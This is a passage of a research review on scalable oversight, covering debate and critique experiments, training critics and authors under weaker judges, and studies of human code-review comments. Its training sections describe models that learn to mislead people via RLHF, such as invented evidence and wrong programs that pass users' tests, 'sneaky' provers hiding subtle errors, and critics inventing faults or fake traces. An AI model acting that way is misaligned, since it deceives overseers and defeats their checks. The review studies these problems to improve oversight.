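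The results conflict less than they appear to, because the studies compared debate with different baselines. Parrish and colleagues compared people who had quotations and arguments with people who had the same quotations but no arguments. Khan and colleagues' 60% figure comes from people who had neither. If Parrish and colleagues had made only that kind of comparison, they would also have reported a success, because their judges did better with quotations and arguments than with the story alone.

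This does not explain Michael and colleagues' result, since their lone adviser could quote the story too. There, it probably matters that the judge could not read the full story. An adviser defending a wrong answer can leave out the passage that refutes it, and then only an opponent can supply that passage. A judge who can read the story might find it without help. Elasky and colleagues point out that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can see the text, which suggests that some of the gain comes from supplying evidence rather than from better checking. This also fits the fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues, whose raters could search the web and gained nothing from opposing AI arguments.

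Using software to check quotations cannot explain much of the difference on its own, because the quotations in Parrish and colleagues' experiments were also genuine, and judges could click through to each one. These checks matter more when the text is hidden, because the judge then has no other way to catch an invented quotation.

Extra rounds also don't seem to help much. A second round did not help in Parrish and colleagues' experiment. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), AI judges were about equally accurate after one turn or two. When Elasky and colleagues removed the rebuttals from their debates, the AI judges' accuracy did not measurably change, and a single critique provided most of the benefit. In a preliminary test, letting the judge ask questions made no significant difference.

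The time limit may also have mattered, since 90 seconds is hardly enough to read four quotations and two arguments and then look anything up. But the judges with five minutes did not benefit from the arguments either, so the time limit is at best a partial explanation.

None of these debates tested the long arguments with hidden flaws that worried Barnes and Christiano. A 5,000-word story has a limited number of relevant passages, and an honest debater can find them.

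### Judging a critique of a critique

If a critique is easier to judge than the work, a critique of that critique may be easier still. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* with 32 graduates, most of them experienced data annotators. One person answered an exam question and explained the answer. Another read two such answers, compared them in a critique and gave an answer. A third read both answers and two critiques of them, critiqued the critiques and gave a final answer.

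The questions were multiple-choice, with 64 from each of five kinds of exam. The arrows in the table go from answering alone, to judging answers, to judging critiques.

| Exam | Accuracy | Minutes | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1% → 58.1% → 60.9% | 18.4 → 17.0 → 15.8 | 3.1 → 3.3 → 3.5 |
| Mathematics | 66.3% → 82.5% → 90.6% | 14.6 → 14.6 → 15.5 | 3.2 → 3.9 → 4.0 |
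| Chinese reading | 71.6% → 78.7% → 84.4% | 17.8 → 13.9 → 10.3 | 3.8 → 4.0 → 4.1 |
| Figure puzzles | 65.0% → 75.0% → 79.7% | 16.7 → 16.0 → 15.0 | 3.9 → 4.2 → 4.3 |
| Civil service exam | 69.7% → 84.4% → 85.9% | 16.3 → 15.5 → 12.6 | 3.8 → 4.0 → 4.0 |

Accuracy rose at every step. People who judged critiques took 13.8 minutes on average, compared with 15.4 for those who judged answers and 16.8 for those who answered alone. Wen and colleagues added one more level on the English and mathematics exams. Accuracy rose again, to 67.2% in English and 93.8% in mathematics, and the time fell to just over 14 minutes.

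But people at each level also saw everything from the levels below. Someone who judged critiques had seen four earlier attempts at the question, so the task may have been easier because they had more help, not because critiques are easier to judge than answers. Wen and colleagues tried to allow for this by comparing the final answers with majority votes that took about the same total effort. Judging critiques beat a vote among the people who judged answers by 0 to 4 percentage points, and by about 1.6 points on average, or one question in 64.

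The experiment also measured whether people chose the right answer to the exam question, not whether they could tell if a particular critique was valid. They could get the answer right without reading the critiques, or get it wrong after correctly spotting a bad one. The averages do not show how often two mistaken critiques misled someone who would otherwise have been right.

Wen and colleagues then replaced the earlier participants with an AI model and used exams that were too hard for most of the human judges. These judges did lack expertise. Working alone, they answered 43.8% of the mathematics questions and 34.4% of the English questions correctly. The AI was one of two versions of Qwen2.5, which is now an old model, and the larger version did much better than the judges on both exams.

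| Exam and AI model | Judging AI answers | Judging AI critiques | Judging AI critiques of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, smaller model | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| Mathematics, larger model | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
| English, smaller model | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| English, larger model | 67.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% |

Seeing the AI's answers helped a lot. Adding critiques improved accuracy in three of the four cases, by 1.6 to 7.8 points, and reduced it in the fourth. Adding critiques of those critiques reduced accuracy in three of the four. The percentages are consistent with 64 judgments each, so most of these changes amount to one to three judgments and could be due to chance. Average times fell slightly, from 20.6 minutes to 19.7 and then 18.2.

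People's confidence did not reliably show whether the extra level had helped. On the English exam with the smaller model, people were most confident when judging critiques of critiques, but less accurate than those who judged only critiques. Wen and colleagues also removed every question that the model always got right or always got wrong. This excluded cases in which all the AI's answers were wrong, where an overseer most needs a good critique.

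Earlier evidence also suggests that a critique is not always easier to judge than the work it critiques. In a study by Saunders and colleagues, people comparing critiques for helpfulness agreed with one another about 75% of the time, the same as when they compared the summaries being critiqued. McAleese and colleagues found that people often disagreed about which of two critiques was better, but agreed more when they had a description of a known bug and could look for it in each critique.

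### A small trial in peer review

*Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (Wang, Spinde and colleagues, 2026) tried a similar arrangement on a single paper. ICLR, a major AI conference, had rejected the paper in 2025 after its four reviewers scored it 3, 6, 6 and 8 out of 10. The researchers had ChatGPT-5.1 write a detailed critique without a rating. Four people with research experience in AI then judged the critique and rated the paper.

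All four judges found this easier than writing a full review, though the researchers asked for their impressions and did not report times. Three thought it improved the quality of their work. The fourth thought it reduced quality and worried that the critique might be biased. The judges had relevant expertise and could open the paper, but only two opened it.

Their ratings were 5, 5, 5 and 6, much closer together than those of the original reviewers. Wang and colleagues suggest that the shared critique may have drawn everyone towards the middle. Nobody knows what rating the paper deserved, so it is impossible to tell whether the closer ratings were more accurate. The two people who never opened the paper could judge whether the critique was clear and consistent, but they could not tell whether it described a flaw that the paper did not have.

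The AI also examined the original reviewers' critiques and objected to something in each of the four. When the researchers had it examine its own critique, it found no problems and gave the paper an 8.

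## Training experiments: critics and authors rewarded by a weaker judge

Most of the critics and debaters in these experiments had no chance to adapt to the people judging them, but training makes this possible. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many outputs, a judge scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more common. If the judge is weaker than the model, a wrong output that looks right can also score well.

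Suppose a critic earns one point whenever the overseer accepts its critique. Omar accepts 95% of critiques, true or false, so under him a critic earns no more for a real fault than for an invented one. Ruth accepts 90% of correct critiques and 15% of false ones, so under her a critic earns 0.75 points more on average for a real fault. The size of this gap depends on the format, because it is harder to get an invented fault accepted when the critique is a failing test than when it is a paragraph.

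Ruth's 15% also applies only to a critic that is not trying to fool her. If all three of the false critiques she accepted were about a software library she did not know, training would make such critiques more common, because no other false ones earned a reward. She would then accept a growing share of false critiques, even though she checked as carefully as before. Critiques in a good format therefore have to stay easy to check after a model has made thousands of attempts to fool the judge. None of the experiments below compared critics trained in different formats, so any conclusion about format drawn from them is an inference.

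### Training on people's approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured this effect on authors. In RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), an automatic stand-in for human ratings usually scores the outputs. One small model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and another wrote programs. For the questions, the stand-in was trained on people's ratings of similar arguments or of chatbot replies in general. For the programs, the stand-in was whether they passed the two easiest tests for each problem, because people in a pilot study had checked each program with an average of only 2.4 simple tests.

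People then judged outputs from before and after the training without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for each answer and ten minutes for each program, which they could run on their own tests.

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | People's error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
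| Questions, general chatbot ratings | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models barely improved at the tasks. People used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after the models were trained, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540), so they did not put in less effort. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models got better at the tasks and misled people far less often.

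The trained model's arguments for wrong answers contained more convincing invented evidence and fewer contradictions, the clue that had most often alerted readers to wrong explanations in the fact-checking experiment by Si and colleagues. Before training, a wrong program typically failed the first test a person wrote, but afterwards wrong programs could pass all three to five of a person's tests. Their logic was also more tangled, which made people more dependent on those tests.

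The training exploited how little a few passed tests prove. There is more hope for critiques, because one genuine failure is enough to show a fault. However, a critic trained for approval could still win it with a wrong expected result or a false diagnosis, as in the median example.

### Training authors to be easy to check

Rewarding a model only for correct answers can also make its work harder to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model from the GPT-4 family this way on school maths problems. Its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible, even when the answers were right. People had 45 seconds to judge each solution. They made nearly twice as many errors on the highly optimised solutions as on less optimised ones, according to OpenAI's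 *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

Kirchner and colleagues then added a verifier, a model trained with about a thousandth of the author's computing power. In each round, the verifier learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones. The author then wrote solutions meant to convince the verifier. Its "helpful" role called for right solutions, and its "sneaky" role called for wrong ones. The verifier's next round of training included these solutions, so a trick that had worked once became less likely to work again.

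Let V be the verifier's score for a solution, minus the average score for solutions to the same problem in the same role. The author's reward was:

- V, if V was above zero and the answer suited the role
- −V, if V was above zero and the answer did not suit the role
- −1, if V was zero or below

A helpful author therefore lost points for a convincing wrong solution, and lost more the more convincing it was. It also lost a point for a right solution that the verifier found less convincing than average. A reward that put correctness ahead of convincingness worked less well. The researchers suspect that the two roles developed different styles, which the verifier could learn to recognise instead of the errors.

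In the main test with people, 75 contractors made 15,983 judgements. They became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful solutions from later rounds. By the end they did about as well as they had with solutions from the original model, which had learned partly from mathematics written by people. But according to OpenAI, this training improved the model's own accuracy only half as much as training for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this shortfall a "legibility tax".

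No person took part in the training itself, so the small verifier stood in for a hurried human reader. Training with a verifier ten times smaller was unstable and produced garbled solutions. A verifier as large as the author did not get harder to fool from round to round, perhaps because the author could predict its mistakes. Kirchner and colleagues caution that different training settings might have fixed both problems.

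The sneaky author's errors became subtler. One late solution calculated the paint needed to cover 1,150 square feet of rooms at 400 square feet per gallon. It gave 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 and charged for four gallons, but the correct figure is 2.875, so three gallons are enough. A critique that quoted the division would take seconds to check. In a pilot study, people seemed to get worse at judging sneaky solutions in later rounds, but the ten participants saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness may have affected the result. In the same pilot, rewarding convincingness alone did not significantly change how accurately people judged the solutions.

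Two years later, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, tried to avoid the loss of accuracy. They put the legible model's accuracy at 60%, against 80% for the one trained only to be correct. They trained a solver only to get the right answer, and a separate translator to rewrite its solution for a small verifier without changing the answer. The solver was right on 57.0% of test problems and the translated solutions on 56.9%. Their own version of the earlier method reached only 22.3%, although Kim and Lee note that it had no room to reason before writing its solution, which could explain part of the gap. They did not test the translations on people, and they base their claim that the translations are easier to read on samples they looked at themselves, which had become shorter and more structured.

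The same division of labour might suit critiques, with one model finding a fault by whatever method works and another turning it into a failing test or an anchored comment. But the translator in this experiment had to preserve only the final answer, not the reasoning. A translator of critiques trained the same way could keep the verdict "this proof is wrong" and replace the real reason with one that the judge is more likely to accept.

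### Rewarding critics for faults that exist

A critic can reach the right verdict for a false reason, and a reward based on verdicts alone will not discourage this. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, ran into the problem when they trained a model to criticise mathematical proofs. The critic listed the faults it found and scored the proof 1 if it was complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it had minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it had a fatal flaw. Mathematicians had already scored the same proofs. The first version of the reward was

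R = R<sub>format</sub> × R<sub>score</sub>, where R<sub>score</sub> = 1 − |s′ − s|

Here s′ is the critic's score and s is the mathematicians' score. R<sub>format</sub> is 1 if the critique follows the required layout and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a proof has a small gap in step 4 and the mathematicians gave it 0.5. A critic that overlooks the gap, invents an error in step 9 and also gives 0.5 earns the full reward. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model, which they call a meta-verifier, to judge whether the reported faults exist and justify the score. Mathematicians rated a set of critiques to provide its training examples. The critic's reward became

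R<sub>V</sub> = R<sub>format</sub> × R<sub>score</sub> × R<sub>meta</sub>

where R<sub>meta</sub> is the meta-verifier's rating of the critique. Because the three terms multiply, a correct score backed by an invented fault earns nothing if the meta-verifier rates the critique 0.

On proofs set aside for testing, the meta-verifier's average rating of the critiques' quality rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the critic's scores stayed as accurate as before. But the critic had trained to earn high ratings from the meta-verifier, so some of the increase could reflect critiques that were better only at satisfying it. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, approval similarly rose without correctness. Ratings from mathematicians would be needed to tell how much the critiques really improved.

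Shao and colleagues also report that checking a reported fault is easier than finding one, and that models need fewer examples to learn to do it. They noticed this while using AI critiques to help people label proofs, but give no measurements. They then automated the labelling. Several critics examined each proof, and several meta-verifiers voted on each critique that reported a fault. A proof received a low score only if the meta-verifiers confirmed enough of the critiques giving it that score, and a full score only if they confirmed no reported fault. The researchers discarded the remaining proofs or sent them to mathematicians. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labelling entirely, and its labels agreed well with experts' judgements in spot checks.

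The model that wrote the proofs also had to criticise them. Its reward was 0.76 times the score for the proof plus 0.24 times the score for the self-critique, provided it kept to the required layout. For a hopeless proof, it would earn 0.24 if it accurately explained why the proof failed and nothing if it called the proof perfect. When merely asked to assess its own proofs, the model had tended to call them correct even when the separate critic easily found flaws.

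Some evidence from outside this loop suggests that the critics were finding real faults. Mathematicians assessed the finished system's proofs on the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate mathematics competition, and it scored 118 out of 120. The author would probably not have become this strong if its reward had been based mainly on invented faults. But the experiment did not measure how long a person would take to check a critique. For software, running a failing test could replace part of the meta-verifier's check, and that part would not depend on the judgment of a second model, which the critic could influence.

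### A critic beside the judge

A critic could also help the judge that awards the points. Elasky and colleagues tested this with weaker models judging stronger ones. A proposer wrote a program or solved a visual puzzle, and another copy of the same model read the answer and decided whether to agree. Both then argued their positions over two rounds. The judge saw the problem, the answer and all the arguments, and ruled on whether the answer was correct. In the main comparison, called consultancy, the proposer defended its answer without a critic. The experiment measured how accurate the judge's rulings would be as rewards, but did not train any model with them.

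The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on right and wrong answers. If three-quarters of the answers are right, a judge that approves everything is 75% accurate but has a macro-F1 of about 43%. The table shows how many points debate added over consultancy, with 95% intervals. It also shows an AI reviewer's estimate of how often the judge did its own checking when it ruled correctly.

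| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge checked: consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) | 82% → 31% |
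| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) | 67% → 53% |

In the first three pairings, the judge accepted fewer wrong answers, the error that training on approval had made more common. These errors fell from 16.0% to 8.7% of all rulings in the first pairing, from 18.3% to 8.3% in the second and from 27.7% to 18.5% in the third. The researchers also tried a second consultant in the two Qwen pairings, but it made no clear difference to one judge and made the other less accurate.

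The judges in the first three pairings ended up within about 3 points of the critic's score. Omar would match that score too, just by agreeing with the critic, so the evidence that these judges were checking comes from the last column. That evidence is limited because a single AI model reviewed samples of 51 to 89 rulings, and no person verified its labels. But the fall from 82% to 31% is too large to be sampling error.

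The gain also shrank when the judge needed less help. Elasky and colleagues repeated the first pairing with a larger judge, with simpler instructions, and with both. (The gains are rounded separately.)

| Judge and instructions | Consultancy | Debate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35B, original | 69.2 | 83.3 | 14.0 |
| 35B, simpler | 77.4 | 84.7 | 7.3 |
| 122B, original | 80.5 | 83.7 | 3.3 |
| 122B, simpler | 82.0 | 83.9 | 1.9 (not significant) |

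Debate brought every judge to about the same level, so the stronger ones gained less. The original instructions told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence, which seems to have led the smaller judge to reject correct programs when it had no critic. About half of the 14-point gain came from removing that handicap.

### Tests that nobody runs and tests that are wrong

The debates also show how a witness can fail to settle a dispute. In one, the critic correctly said that a program gave the wrong output for the input 0. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, replied with a table that wrongly showed the program treating 0 as a special case, and approved the program with 99% confidence. In another, the critic traced a correct program without running it, skipped a step and wrongly claimed that it returned −1 instead of 3. Running the program would have settled either dispute. A written trace looks like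 a failing test, but a critic can make one up as easily as any other text. If training rewards critics for traces that nobody checks by running the program, it may well produce more convincing false traces.

A correct program can fail a test because the test is wrong. Elasky and colleagues used an AI-assisted process to review BigCodeBench, a collection of 1,140 programming tasks with tests, and it flagged problems in 646 of the tasks. One task asked for a series of dates that included the first and last day. For 1 to 10 January that is ten dates, but the test expected nine, so a critic could truthfully report that a correct program failed it.

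In an earlier experiment with this collection, judges who saw a debate accepted 90% of the answers that the tests marked wrong, compared with 30% for judges who saw only the answer. The researchers attribute this mainly to faulty tests and ambiguous instructions, which would mean that some of the "wrong" answers were right. If these tests determined the reward, critics would be rewarded for rejecting correct code.

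### Critiques written for revision

Training can also use critiques as instructions for revision. In *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (Cen, Li and colleagues, 2026), an AI model drafts a detailed description of a video, and a trained person writes a critique explaining what is wrong or missing and how to fix it. The model revises the description, and the person refines the critique until the result is accurate. The researchers used the drafts, critiques and revisions from about 4,000 videos to train Qwen3-VL, an openly available model, which then outperformed Gemini 3.1 Pro.

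Cen and colleagues also found that the accuracy, completeness and constructiveness of the critiques all affected how well the trained models performed. They call a critique constructive if it tells the model what to write instead, much as a suggested fix does.

These results concern how useful a critique is for revision, not how easy it is to check. If a critique says, "Replace 'the camera zooms in' with 'the camera moves forward'," the model can make the change immediately. An overseer who wants to know whether the change is right has to find the shot, watch it and know that a zoom enlarges the picture without moving the camera. Adding the time at which the shot begins would spare the overseer the search but would help the model little with its revision. The best format for a model that revises without checking the critique may therefore differ from the best format for an overseer who has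 to check it.

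## Field records of review comments written by people

A programmer who receives a review comment usually has to decide whether it is right and then revise the code. Companies and open-source projects record both the comments and the revisions, so researchers can study millions of critiques from everyday work. These records show how programmers responded to a comment much more clearly than whether the comment was correct.

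### What Microsoft's developers found useful

For *Characteristics of Useful Code Reviews*, Bosu, Greiler and Bird (2015) first interviewed seven Microsoft developers from four projects. Each developer rated about 20 recent review comments on their own code as useful, somewhat useful or not useful, and explained why. The developers rated about 31% of the 145 comments as not useful.

Developers rated most comments about functional defects, such as logic errors, as useful. They also valued comments that described a situation in which the code might fail, especially one they had not known could arise. Newcomers to a team liked suggestions about its tools and conventions. Some developers rated nitpicks about indentation, spelling or names as useful, while others rated them as only somewhat useful.

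Many of the comments that the developers rated as not useful were false alarms. The rest included praise, remarks about future work, and questions reviewers asked to understand the code. Such questions may teach the reviewer something, but the developers did not count them as useful unless they improved the code. The study's "not useful" category therefore includes many comments that were not wrong.

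### A classifier for 1.5 million comments

Bosu and colleagues then labelled another 844 comments themselves, after reading the discussions and the code. All three labelled the same 100 comments, and their labels differed on only three. They used these labels and the interview ratings to train a decision tree, which sorts comments by a series of simple tests. The first test is whether a later version changed the code on the commented line or within one line of it. The second most important test uses the status of the comment thread, such as "Resolved" or "Won't Fix". The tree also uses the number of comments in the thread, the round of review and the tone of the comment.

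On labelled comments that it had not trained on, the tree was right about 89.1% of the comments it marked as useful, and it found 85.1% of the useful ones. Bosu and colleagues also asked five developers to rate 125 comments on their own recent changes. The published totals imply these results:

| | Developer said useful | Developer said not useful |
|---|---|---|
| Tree said useful | 91 | 14 |
| Tree said not useful | 6 | 14 |

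The tree found nearly all the comments that developers liked, but it also marked as useful half of the 28 that they disliked. That sample is small, and the results on the researchers' own labels imply a lower rate of about one in five.

The researchers applied the tree to 1,496,340 comments from five projects: Azure, Bing, Exchange, Office and Visual Studio. It marked 34.5% of them as not useful, with little variation between projects (31% to 37%). Developers rated 31% of comments as not useful in the interviews and 22% in the later check, so the tree's figure is plausible but may be a little high.

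Reviewers' familiarity with the code made the largest difference. When people reviewed a file for the first time, the tree classified 32% to 37% of their comments as useful, compared with 65% to 71% for people who had reviewed the file before. The benefit levelled off after about five reviews. Having changed the file before also raised the share of useful comments, by 1 to 11 percentage points depending on the project. In four of the five projects, new employees' comments improved during their first year at the company. Being on the same team as the author made almost no difference.

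First-time reviewers probably raise more false alarms, but they also ask more questions, which count as not useful. Authors may also be more willing to act on comments from someone who knows the file. The data cannot separate these explanations.

The share of useful comments fell as the number of files in a change rose. Developers told the researchers that large changes take more time and effort to review thoroughly, so reviewers may skim them and then ask more questions or misread the code. The share also varied by file type. The tree classified 70% of comments on source code as useful, but only 53% of comments on make files, which contain instructions for building a program.

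### Understanding the change

Reviewers who know a file probably write better comments because they understand what the change is for. In an earlier study at Microsoft, *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird (2013) watched and interviewed 17 developers and testers, then surveyed 873 programmers and 165 managers. They found that the main difficulty of review was understanding the change. Among the programmers, 91% said that unfamiliar files took them longer to review, and 82% said that reviewers who knew the files gave different feedback, which was mostly deeper and more detailed. Written comments were often not enough, and reviewers talked to the author in person 20% to 40% of the time.

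The programmers also said that finding defects required more understanding than any other goal of review. This may be why reviews find fewer defects than people expect. Finding defects was the main reason 44% of the programmers gave for reviewing code, but only 78 of the 570 comments that Bacchelli and Bird examined (14%) were about defects. Most of those were about simple logic errors. Another 29% of the comments suggested ways to make code tidier or more readable. Several people complained that reviewers commented on formatting because it was easy.

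Checking a comment probably also requires understanding the program. Someone who does not know a program can confirm a spelling mistake in it, but will struggle to confirm that its design is wrong. If so, the most valuable critiques are often the hardest for an outsider to check.

Google introduced code review partly to force programmers to write code that others could understand, according to the early employee who started the practice. Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues (2018) interviewed that employee for *Modern Code Review*, a case study that also draws on 12 interviews with developers, 44 survey responses and the logs of 9 million changes. They describe a lighter process than at other organisations, with small changes, quick rounds of revision and a single reviewer. Small changes give the reviewer less to understand, and should also make review comments easier to check.

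### What useful means at OpenDev

Turzo and Bosu (2023), in *What Makes a Code Review Useful to OpenDev Developers?*, asked developers in OpenDev, a large open-source community formerly known as OpenStack, an open question about what makes a review useful, and analysed 160 responses. Developers most often mentioned finding defects (44%), closely followed by improving the quality of the code. Language was mentioned by 28%, who wanted comments to be constructive, respectful and understandable. Thirteen people asked for concrete examples, which was the closest any respondent came to asking for a witness.

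The developers also rated types of comment, first from a short definition and then from two real examples of each. Turzo and Bosu separately sorted 2,500 comments from Nova, one of OpenDev's most active projects, into the same types. The table shows some of the results.

| Type of comment | Average rating out of 5 | Share of Nova comments |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or wrongly implemented function | 4.38 | 0.5% |
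| Failure to detect invalid values | 4.16 | 3.7% |
| Error of logic | 4.11 | 2.3% |
| Question about the code | 3.99 | 13.6% |
| Documentation | 3.73 | 33.3% |
| Names | 3.43 | 3.5% |
| Praise | 3.03 | 4.2% |
| Spacing and layout | 2.92 | 3.9% |

The types of comment that OpenDev developers valued most were rare, as they were at Microsoft. OpenDev developers valued questions much more than Microsoft developers did. Some said that a good question can lead to a better design, and that a reviewer's confusion may be a sign that the code is unclear. This resembles Marro and colleagues' obscurity claim, that nobody could check the work in the time available.

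The results on experience only partly match Microsoft's. Reviewers who had contributed more code to the project wrote more useful comments, but having reviewed the same file before made no significant difference. Comments were also less useful when the author and reviewer had often reviewed each other's work. All these factors together had an R² of only 0.026, so they would be almost no help in predicting whether a particular comment was useful.

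Changes that touched more files received relatively more comments about functional defects, while changes with more altered lines received relatively fewer. Turzo and Bosu suggest that files in changes that span many files contain more defects, and that reviewers look less closely when there are many lines.

### When a wrong comment counts as useful

*Hold On! Is My Feedback Useful?* (Ahmed and Eisty, 2025) reports that most research in this area counts a comment as useful if it led to a change in the code. This measure is flawed because people also change code in response to wrong comments.

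Suppose a reviewer attaches the false claim about negative numbers to the sorting line of the median function, along with the fix that makes the code worse. The author is in a hurry, makes the change without replying and marks the thread as resolved. Microsoft's decision tree would very probably classify the comment as useful despite the new fault, because the commented line has changed and the thread's status is favourable. The lack of a reply would also suggest that the comment was useful, since 88% of comments in the labelled data were useful when the author did not reply, compared with 49% when the author did. Bosu and colleagues interpret this lack of a reply as silent agreement.

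A correct comment can fail the same test. If another reviewer points out that the function crashes on an empty list, the author might fix this in a different file by making sure the rest of the program never passes the function an empty list. Nothing near the comment has changed, so the tree may mark it as not useful. A nearby line can also change for an unrelated reason. The researchers tried several distances and chose one line because it gave the best balance between these errors.

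The problem remains when people label the comments. Turzo and Bosu labelled a comment as useful if the code's author accepted it, made the suggested change or explicitly deferred it. They then scored each useful comment with the average rating that developers had given to examples of its type. A false claim that the code fails to detect invalid values would therefore score 4.50 out of 5 if the author accepted it, while a true one would score 0 if the author wrongly dismissed it. The labellers had a separate category for false alarms, but they could use it only if they noticed that the comment was wrong.

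A company that used this measure to assess its reviewers could reward them for reviewing compliant authors. If Ruth and Omar each received the same 100 comments, 75% would count as useful for Ruth and 95% for Omar, because Omar does almost everything reviewers ask.

Authors also have reasons to follow review comments that are unrelated to correctness. At Google, every change to the main body of code must go through review, so an author who argues may have to wait longer for approval. According to Ahmed and Eisty, the Google study found that tone and power could cause communication between authors and reviewers to break down. An author may well rename a variable to please a reviewer without believing the old name was wrong.

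Another difficulty is that code authors could usually have found the fault without help. They wrote the code, know what it is for and can often tell at a glance whether a comment is right, which is why Bosu and colleagues relied on their ratings. A comment that an author can confirm in seconds may take an outsider hours, so the field records could make a format look much easier to check than it would be for a non-expert.

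### Short, polite and certain

In Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, code authors could respond to a review comment by clicking "Done". *A dataset for identifying actionable feedback in collaborative software development* (Meyers, Munaiah and colleagues, 2018) compared 2,994 comments marked "Done" with 800 that authors had apparently not acted on. The comments that authors acted on were shorter, more polite, more formal and less uncertain, and they contained fewer separate statements per word.

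A click on "Done" was a good sign that the author had acted, since 97% of the clicks that the researchers checked went with a change to the code. A missing click was a much weaker sign that the author had done nothing. The researchers examined 2,047 comments that did not end in "Done" and found evidence of action for all but 800. Authors clicked "Done" for 43% of all reviewers' comments, but if the sample is representative, they acted on about 78%. Counting only clicks would therefore miss nearly half of the comments that authors acted on.

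Meyers and colleagues conclude that the way reviewers express their feedback strongly influences whether authors act on it, but their data show only an association, which could have other causes. A reviewer who wants a variable renamed can ask briefly and confidently, while one who suspects a deep flaw may need several hesitant sentences, and the first request is easier to carry out. Reviewers may also sound certain because they are right. To test whether confident wording itself persuades people, researchers would have to present the same comments, some of them false, in both confident and hesitant versions. If it does, a critic could get more comments acted on by leaving out honest doubts, and the overseer would lose a clue about which comments to check.

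Bosu and colleagues found a similar pattern in single words. Useful comments more often contained instructions such as "fix", "remove" and "move", while comments that were not useful more often contained question words such as "why" and "how", as well as the words "test" and "fail". The result for "test" and "fail" is weak evidence about failing tests as a format, because reviewers also use the word "test" when they ask how the author tested a change, and the researchers labelled such questions as not useful.

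Simpler measures of writing have been less informative. Meyers and colleagues report that a 2017 study by Rahman and colleagues found mostly insignificant links between usefulness and features such as reading ease. Ahmed and Eisty built a much larger set of measures, covering style, tone, jargon and the presence of code, but they predicted usefulness better from just the words in a comment, or by giving the comment to GPT-4o. A comment's words reflect its content as well as its style, so content may explain some of what looks like an effect of style.

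### Seven kinds of explanation

Many comments do not give a reason. Widyasari, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Explanations*, examined 793 comments from five of Google's open-source projects. Google's guidelines encourage reviewers to explain themselves, but 42% of the comments suggested a change without explaining why, 38% gave both a suggestion and an explanation, 10% gave only an explanation and 10% gave neither. One comment was the single word "ASSERT", meaning that the code's author should replace one testing command with another. That might be enough for the author, but an outsider would have nothing to check.

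The researchers then sorted 298 of the explanations into seven kinds. The table's last column, which was not part of their study, is an assessment of what each kind requires of a reader.

| Kind of explanation | Share | Example | What a reader could do to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem with the current code | 40% | The code never uses the time zone, so it does not need it | Read the code |
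| Benefit of the suggestion | 25% | A new name would be a little clearer | Compare the two names |
| Rule or principle | 10% | The style guide forbids this, with a link | Look up the rule |
| Personal preference or opinion | 9% | The reviewer finds a name confusing | Ask whether others agree |
| Future implications | 3% | Later features may also need to freeze pages | Ask someone who knows the plans |
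| Similar example | 13% together with the next row | Other code does the same job, with a link | Compare the two pieces of code |
| Test scenario | See the row above | The test will crash if this value is false | Make the value false and run the test |

A test scenario is the closest to a witness, although reviewers usually described the scenario without supplying a test the author could run. A link to a rule, or a similar example, at least gives an outsider a place to start checking. These three kinds made up only about 23% of the explanations. The most common kind, a statement of what is wrong with the code, is as hard to check as the paragraph about the median function.

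In one discussion, a reviewer asked an author to declare a variable in a particular place so that the programming language would "know about it". The author asked why this was necessary. The reviewer cited a project rule that programmers should always declare such variables, and the author made the change. It is hard to tell from this whether the author understood the reason or simply deferred to the rule.

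Experienced reviewers explained their comments no more often than novices, but they used a wider range of explanations and were more likely to discuss future implications. Widyasari and colleagues also asked GPT-3.5 to rewrite comments using a different kind of explanation. Five programmers checked 90 of the results and judged nearly all of them correct and of the intended kind. A tool like this could make a vague complaint easier to check by turning it into a test scenario. It could also supply a plausible rule for a false complaint, a risk the study did not test.

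The study cannot show which explanations work best, because the researchers kept only comments that a version of Microsoft's decision tree had classed as useful, including some without any explanation. A comparison would also need the comments that authors ignored or rejected, and an independent judgment of which comments were right.

### Whether a comment steers the next reviewer

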